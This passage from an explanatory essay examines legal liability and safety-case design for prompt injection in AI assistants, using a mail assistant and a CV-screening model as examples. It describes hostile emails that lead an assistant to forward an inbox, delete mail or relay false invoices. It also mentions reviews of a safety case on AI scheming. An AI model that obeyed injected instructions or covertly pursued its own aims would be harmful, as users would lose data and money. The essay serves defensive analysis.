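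A user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. The Directive's example is a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Integrators will probably argue that users who approved a harmful action were also at fault. But recital 31 treats a lack of concentration as foreseeable in machinery operators, and clicking through the twentieth approval request of the day looks very similar. The argument is weaker still if the user could not see the hostile text.

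The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult for someone who cannot see the model's inputs. Once the claim is plausible, the Directive allows courts to order the company to disclose evidence, and the assistant's logs would be an obvious request. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts the presumption. Courts can also relax the standard of proof in technically complex cases, and the recitals mention claims that would otherwise require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

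### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance and relies mainly on public authorities to enforce them. Its rules about attacks cover *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many uses in employment, education and essential services. The category does not include an ordinary mail assistant, but it probably includes the recruiter's screening model that David C described, which a hidden line in a CV could fool.

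The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". According to the accompanying explanation in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, providers should take suitable measures against malicious third parties. The duty therefore falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

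The wording fits a hidden instruction in a CV reasonably well. The better reading is that the applicant was "unauthorised", since nobody allowed them to change how the system ranks candidates, but a provider could deny this because the applicant had permission to submit the CV. A provider might also deny that a model's tendency to follow instructions in text is a vulnerability, much as GitHub described its own case as an architectural limitation. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security and sets no maximum attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

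These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the screening tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must carry out adversarial testing regardless of what their customers build.

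Article 25 of the AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. If an employer starts using a general mail assistant to rank job applicants, it changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, so it becomes the provider and takes on the duty to make the system resist attacks. Under the version in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider then has to help, which includes telling the employer about "known limitations and failure modes". But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its documentation may therefore leave the employer responsible for resisting attacks without being told the system's known weaknesses.

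The article also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their models, tools and services, specifying the information and technical access the providers need to comply. This is the closest the law comes to assume-guarantee contracts, because identified suppliers must write down what another party may rely on. However, the article doesn't require suppliers to guarantee any level of resistance to injection.

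Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. This would exempt the suppliers of many MCP servers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles in the Act suggest. Someone who sends a CV or an email supplies nothing on the article's list, so nobody has to seek an agreement with them.

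The AI Act does not itself give the rejected applicant a claim for damages, but it can strengthen a product liability claim. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. This would rarely help a job applicant, whose loss is financial, but could help someone injured by an AI system in a medical device.

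### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software much more generally, so it can apply to a mail assistant that the AI Act treats as low-risk. Manufacturers must design products to meet cybersecurity requirements and must handle vulnerabilities found later. The Act as adopted requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most of the other requirements from 11 December 2027. It may not cover an assistant that runs entirely as a web service.

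The rules on handling vulnerabilities could change how companies respond to researchers like Guan, whose reports led to no advisories. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer has to publish information about the vulnerability it fixes. But a company that called the problem a design limitation and shipped no update might never have to publish this information.

Some products will fall under both acts. NASK's *AI security standardisation from the AI Act perspective* describes a single conformity assessment for them, which by default follows the AI Act.

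### When the crime is the foreseeable risk

American courts reached a similar rule about third parties through negligence cases. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of that case law by the American Law Institute, applies when a defendant was careless because someone else might do something harmful. If that person then does it, the defendant is still liable, even if the act was a crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken cannot escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

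The same argument applies to the mail assistant. An integrator that lets an assistant read strangers' email and send anything to anyone is careless mainly because a stranger might exploit the combination. Companies would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen this. Microsoft, for example, has publicly called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk. Such a statement protects a company from promising too much, but it also shows that the company knew of the danger.

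The rule does not make an integrator careless if it took reasonable precautions, even if they failed. It also covers only the risks that made the conduct careless, so an integrator that failed to restrict outgoing mail would not be liable under it for a burglary at its offices. English courts, by contrast, generally impose no duty to prevent a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing, but they make exceptions, for instance where the defendant created the danger.

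The claimant must also show that better precautions would probably have prevented the loss. Suppose 8.5% of test attacks succeeded against the model the integrator chose, and 0.5% succeeded against another model it could have used. At most 0.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 6%, of the attacks that beat the first model could also have beaten the second. If the hostile email resembled the test attacks, the second model would have had at least a 94% chance of resisting it, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the second model's rate were 5%, the same calculation would show only that the chance was at least 41%, so the claimant would need more evidence.

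The integrator could object that a determined attacker would have written a different email for the better model. This objection is weaker if the missing precaution was a rule in software. A tool that sends mail only to addresses the user has named would have blocked any attempt to forward the inbox to a stranger, however the email was worded.

Most American states also reduce damages in proportion to the user's own share of the fault, and a few bar the claim entirely. A user who gave the assistant access to everything and told it to handle the inbox unsupervised might lose part of the award. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the victim of a false invoice may be no more able to recover in negligence than under the EU's Directive.

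### What official guidance expects of each party

A court can use official guidance to decide what a careful company would have done, although the guidance does not create liability by itself. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has the most detailed division of roles. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later for a European standard, EN 304 223.

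The code assigns duties mainly to developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy it; and data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. The mail assistant's integrator would usually be both a developer and an operator. Developers and operators must give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risks of granting them. This duty matters most for third-party content because either party can carry it out without knowing who will write the next email.

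When developers find a threat they cannot resolve, the code requires them to tell the operators, who must in turn tell the users. The same idea appears in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with agencies from other countries. These guidelines place more of the burden on providers of AI components, who should take responsibility for security outcomes further down the supply chain because users often lack the visibility or expertise to understand the risks.

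The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view of what developers can achieve. In its report on attacks against AI systems, NIST found "no foolproof defence that their developers can employ", as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. In the 2025 edition, NIST suggests that application designers assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources, and design the system accordingly, for example by using several models with different permissions.

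## Writing third-party content into a safety case

An integrator who follows NIST's advice and designs for injection still has to convince somebody that the result is safe enough. In aviation, nuclear power and several other industries, companies usually do this with a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to assess their own systems comprehensively. A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, and the company has to argue otherwise with evidence.

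### A context the developer does not know

A safety case covers a system only in a stated context. If one assistant summarises a company's own press releases and another uses the same model to summarise a public inbox, only the second needs much of an argument about hostile strangers. Buhl and colleagues therefore make scope one of the four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and states the assumptions under which the case holds.

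The developer of a general-purpose model can't be very specific about the deployment context. Buhl and colleagues expect that it will often be widespread deployment, with many people using the model in open-ended ways. In their sketch of a safety case, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff. This addresses misuse by users, but not by third parties who write content the model reads.

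The integrator knows much more about the context than the model's developer does. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a government system that evaluates tenders as its case study. The owner of such a system knows that bidders write the documents it reads and that every bidder wants to win. The model's developer may not know the system exists.

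But the integrator knows less about the model. Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases in older industries rely on fixed system boundaries and well-understood components. Some unexpected AI behaviour, such as prompt injection, appears only in tests under realistic conditions. The developer may also update the model without involving the integrator, so the model reading the mail may not be the version the integrator tested.

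### Gaps in Google DeepMind's published case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerns scheming, the risk that a model covertly pursues its own aims, which is a separate problem from injection. But any safety case needs to describe the system and its surroundings. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce found DeepMind's description too thin.

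The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also the software around it, such as tools, memory and guardrails. Google DeepMind had not defined the system's access to tools or the internet, or explained what would happen when it updated the model. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The case was supposed to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but Google DeepMind did not tie this limit to anything measurable.

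The reviewers drew up their own model of the system, with eleven components. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. Third-party content arrives through several of the others. The tool gateway fetches it, the software that assembles the prompt places it beside the user's request, and the memory store may keep it for later sessions. The published case does not describe these parts, so readers cannot work out from it how much third-party text the language model would read.

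The reviewers commended Google DeepMind for publishing the case and think the gaps reflect the state of the field. They were unsure whether the company had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it as a research exercise, for which a vaguer description would be easier to excuse.

No published safety case for a frontier model appears to treat third-party content as a separate hazard. Developers do publish attack success rates, some in the system cards for new models. Those rates could be used as evidence in a safety case, but they are not an argument that a particular product is safe.

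### Component safety cases

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to use Google DeepMind's safety case as a customer might. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software. A team of four spent twelve weeks drafting RobotCorp's safety case, hoping to include Google DeepMind's as a ready-made part.

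This mostly failed. Google DeepMind's claim concerned its own internal use and relied on its own oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. The claim also covered only severe harm, which the reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Several objections to the argument also remained unanswered.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a *component safety case* with each frontier model, for customers to use in their own cases. It would have three parts:

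- *Conditions of use*: the assumptions under which the developer's claim about the model holds, and what they oblige the integrator to do.
- *Failure analysis*: the known ways in which the model fails or attackers can exploit it, with reliability figures, so that integrators do not have to discover the hazards for themselves.
- *Calibration data*: capability tests for an identified configuration of the model, which an integrator can use to judge how dangerous the model would be if it worked against the product.

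Barrett and colleagues had a scheming model in mind for the last part, but a model that follows instructions in a hostile email poses much the same problem for the integrator's controls.

### The safety manual and its relatives

Conditions of use are ordinary practice in other fields, and Barrett and colleagues cite three standards as models. The first is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It requires a *safety manual* for every component that a manufacturer claims is compliant, as the 61508 Association explains in *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), because integrators typically don't know in detail how a component works and have to rely on what the manufacturer provides. For example, according to the OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, the manual for a device that exchanges safety data over a factory network has to include instructions for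 setting up and testing the device, the probability of failure for each connection, and a way to calculate response time.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a closer parallel to a general-purpose model. A *safety element out of context* is a component that a supplier develops before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions of use based on a plausible car, and the carmaker later checks them against the real car. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. If the car has no such circuit, the carmaker has to add one or find another argument for safety.

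The third model is EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling, where the conditions are called *safety-related application conditions*. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the latest edition, separates generic products from the specific applications that use them. It is meant to let national railways accept one another's approvals of generic products, though not of any single installation. The standard includes a template for recording application conditions and a section on safety cases that depend on other safety cases.

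These standards are a less reliable guide to attacks. In *Presentation on clarification note on safe integration* (2022), ERA, the EU's railway agency, takes all three to be about hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. CENELEC acknowledges that cyberattacks can make a signalling system unsafe but leaves detailed security requirements to other standards. A model that obeys a hostile email isn't malfunctioning as a stuck relay is, because its developer trained it to follow instructions in text. Many conditions in a traditional manual are also physical ones that an engineer can measure, such as supply voltage, whereas no instrument measures whether an email's author is hostile.

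### Can a condition of use pass the problem to the integrator?

There is a good argument that a safety case can cover third-party content. The people who write that content have agreed to nothing, but the developer and the integrator have an agreement with each other. The developer can claim that its model is safe enough in a product provided that the integrator limits what the model can do after reading strangers' text. An integrator who relies on that claim takes on the obligation to set those limits. An identifiable company is then responsible for what hostile text can cause, even though nobody is responsible for the text itself, and the remaining assumption is about the integrator rather than about strangers.

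For the safety argument to work, the integrator has to be able to meet each condition of use and verify that it holds, and the developer has to find out when it fails. A condition worded as "The integrator shall ensure that inputs contain no malicious instructions" falls short because it only transfers the old assumption about third parties to a company that cannot make it true.

Integrators can't meet a condition that requires clean inputs, but they can easily mark all third-party content with special tokens, a defence called spotlighting, and prove that they have done so. This only lowers the attack success rate, however. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the best evidence for spotlighting comes from controlled tests, which do not show that it would still work when an agent repeatedly fetches and rewrites hostile material.

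Conditions about an agent's permissions are more useful than conditions about the content it reads. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design that needs no assumption about what outside text contains. The agent acts by writing programs in Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. The trusted components are the compiler, a library of permitted operations, the software that runs the programs and, optionally, a local model for confidential material. All outside content is untrusted, and so is the cloud model behind the agent, which the design assumes may be working with the attacker. Hostile text can still influence the agent, but the compiler rejects any program that uses a permission the agent does not have. An integrator can meet the condition "run the agent only through this compiler", but only by building the product that way.

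A condition can also be achievable but useless. For example, "Connect no source that strangers can write to" would rule out mail assistants, so a developer that advertises its model for reading email cannot sensibly impose it.

The integrator can easily verify its own software. Its engineers can send the assistant mail from an outside account and see what happens. Claims about the model are harder to check, because a model that resists attacks in one setting may often fail in another, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Calibration data would help only if it came from a setting like the integrator's.

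*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes another kind of evidence, which comes from comparing an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Suppose the mail assistant's plan is to read the inbox and send one summary to the user's manager. If a hostile email can make the real assistant reveal something that the reference assistant would not, the injection caused the difference. The integrator therefore doesn't have to write a separate policy for each task about what the assistant may release. But the comparison relies on a fixed plan, and it would probably not count a convincing false invoice as a failure, because the reference model can still believe false claims in untrusted content.

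The weakest premise is that the developer will hear about failures. A developer that serves its model over the internet processes every request, but it cannot see what the integrator's software does with the reply, so it doesn't know whether the mail tool still rejects strangers' addresses. The integrator may discover a failure and prefer not to report it. The developer needs to know because an attack that works on one product may well work on others with the same model, and because its safety claim covers few of the products people use if customers routinely break a condition.

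Warnings also have to go in the other direction. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that a safety case define what triggers a reassessment, how operators collect reports of near misses and when the case stops being valid. RobotCorp's draft, for example, limits its claim to three months, and if the company moves to a new version of Gemini, the agent loses permission to add code to the product until the company has revalidated it. Developers and integrators could write similar rules into their agreements. The vendors who paid Guan for his findings and published no advisories set a discouraging precedent.

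### A register for the mail assistant

An integrator can keep its assumptions in a register. Ciliberto and colleagues want someone to be responsible for each assumption in their Proof-Carrying Contracts. A register can record who that is, how anyone would notice that the assumption had failed, and what they would do about it. The invented example below is for a mail assistant that summarises the inbox, drafts replies and sends mail on request.

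| Assumption | Claim that depends on it | Who can make it true | Evidence | How someone notices a failure | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers can write to the inbox but cannot add to the list of approved recipients | Mail goes only to addresses the user named | Integrator and mail provider | Attempts to add an address from an outside account | The integrator repeats the test whenever it connects a new source | The integrator disconnects the source |
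| The sending tool rejects every address not on that list | Mail goes only to addresses the user named | Integrator | Code review, and tests in which the model tries to write to strangers | Software compares sent mail with the list | The integrator turns off sending and tells affected users |
| The assistant has no tool that deletes mail permanently | A hostile email cannot destroy the mailbox | Integrator and mail provider | The provider's list of permissions, and a trial recovery | The provider's log shows unusual deletions | The provider restores the mail and the integrator withdraws access |
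| The model is the version that the integrator tested | The test results apply | Developer, by giving notice, and integrator, by fixing the version | A version number recorded with each reply | Software checks the number daily | The integrator repeats its tests before the new version reads mail |
| The model rarely misreports an email because of instructions in it | Summaries are usually faithful | Developer for its test results, integrator for its own tests | Attack success rate in a mail setting | Staff compare a sample of summaries with the emails, and users complain | The assistant shows the original text in place of a summary |
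| Senders are honest | Summaries are true, and replies contain nothing harmful | Nobody | Known attacks contradict it | Often nobody does until someone loses money | No plan |

A developer could make the rules about sending and deleting conditions of use, and in return it would have to notify the integrator of a new version.

The rule about deletion is necessary even if the integrator installs software that checks where every argument came from. Fan and colleagues exclude from PACT's guarantee any attack in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values. For example, an email might get the assistant to empty the archive without supplying an address or file name, so the check would find nothing suspicious. The integrator therefore has to decide which tools the assistant can use at all.

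The entry on misreporting has owners, but they would be slow to notice a failure. Suppose hostile text distorts one summary in 10,000 and the integrator's staff check one in 100. On average, they would find one distorted summary per million produced. If 5,000 users each received one summary a day, that would take about 200 days. Users might complain sooner, but only if they had also read the original email.

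### Removing "senders are honest"

If no party is responsible for making an assumption true, the safety case needs either strong evidence for it or a design change so that nothing depends on it. The evidence here is against the assumption that senders are honest, so the integrator has to rework every claim that depends on it.

The claim about where mail goes no longer depends on honesty, because the sending tool enforces the list of approved recipients.

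Replies are more difficult. If the user asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question from the email thread, the user has authorised both the reply and the recipient, but the supplier may control what the reply contains. *APEX* leaves gaps like this to task-specific rules. The integrator could add a rule that the software removes links and attachments from drafts that draw on outside text. The software could also show each draft beside the email it answers and leave the user to press send. The user could then see the text that led to the proposed action, which approval requests often leave out, though some users will still press send without reading either the draft or the email.

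No design can guarantee that a stranger's statements are true, so the integrator has to narrow the claim about summaries. In the register, the integrator can claim that the summary shows who made each statement and links to the original email, and drop the claim that the statements are correct. The integrator can also prevent the software from turning requests in emails into tasks on the user's list. If Barracuda's invoice email arrived, the user would see that someone claiming to be a supplier had announced new bank details, and would have to decide whether to believe it.

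After these changes, the integrator can delete "senders are honest" from the register. However, the product is less convenient, and the entry on misreporting matters more than before. The integrator also has to add the assumption that users do not treat a summary as confirmation of what a sender claims. The integrator can influence whether this holds by how it presents summaries, and can test it with real users. If the users are payroll clerks and the tests go badly, it might stop summarising emails from first-time senders.

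The RobotCorp team similarly could not make a case for using the coding agent throughout the company, so it limited the agent to the product development team and added controls and mitigations. Even then, RobotCorp changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

### False comfort

Buhl and colleagues report that Nancy Leveson and others criticize safety cases for giving a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write or to review effectively. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

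A register is especially open to this criticism because a table with a name in every row looks complete, even though the people named may never have agreed to anything and the evidence may be a year old. Some entries will be vague about who does what. The OPC Foundation, for example, leaves one timing setting to "either the vendor or the integrator, or both". That may be harmless for a factory device, which somebody has to configure before it runs, but with a mail assistant each company could assume that the other had done the work.

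Barrett and colleagues worry about safety cases that are more coherent than they should be. Their questions for reviewers include whether awkward facts are missing and whether a case holds together only because someone has narrowed the system's boundary. Conditions of use make it easy to narrow the boundary. A developer could exclude all third-party content and write a faultless safety case, even though hardly anybody uses the model without it.

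Defenders reply that the gaps exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases require developers to make implicit assumptions explicit. The mail assistant's design had to change because nobody could name an owner for the assumption "senders are honest" in its register. Without a register, an integrator could have shipped the first version and never noticed that it relied on senders being honest.

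This reply is convincing only if a gap has consequences. Barrett and colleagues describe a related register, in which a decision-maker lists the parts of a safety case they do not fully understand and records whether the decision depends on understanding each one. If it does, they have to resolve the gap, give a good reason for trusting someone else's understanding, or not decide. Similarly, an integrator could refuse to release a product while any of its safety claims depends on an assumption that has neither an owner nor strong evidence.

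A register also cannot expose a gap that nobody thought to list. The RobotCorp team had analysed how its coding agent might cause harm and held a session to look for objections. It had still missed the risk that the agent might give another malicious party access to systems or data, which a hostile web page could cause. The team noticed this only when it compared its case with British government guidance on human insiders. The trial was small and the team was testing its own method, so it is only modest evidence that such exercises work, though it is better evidence that they need a comparison from outside.

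Outside review need not be a huge undertaking. The review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and some reviewers had never worked on a safety case before.
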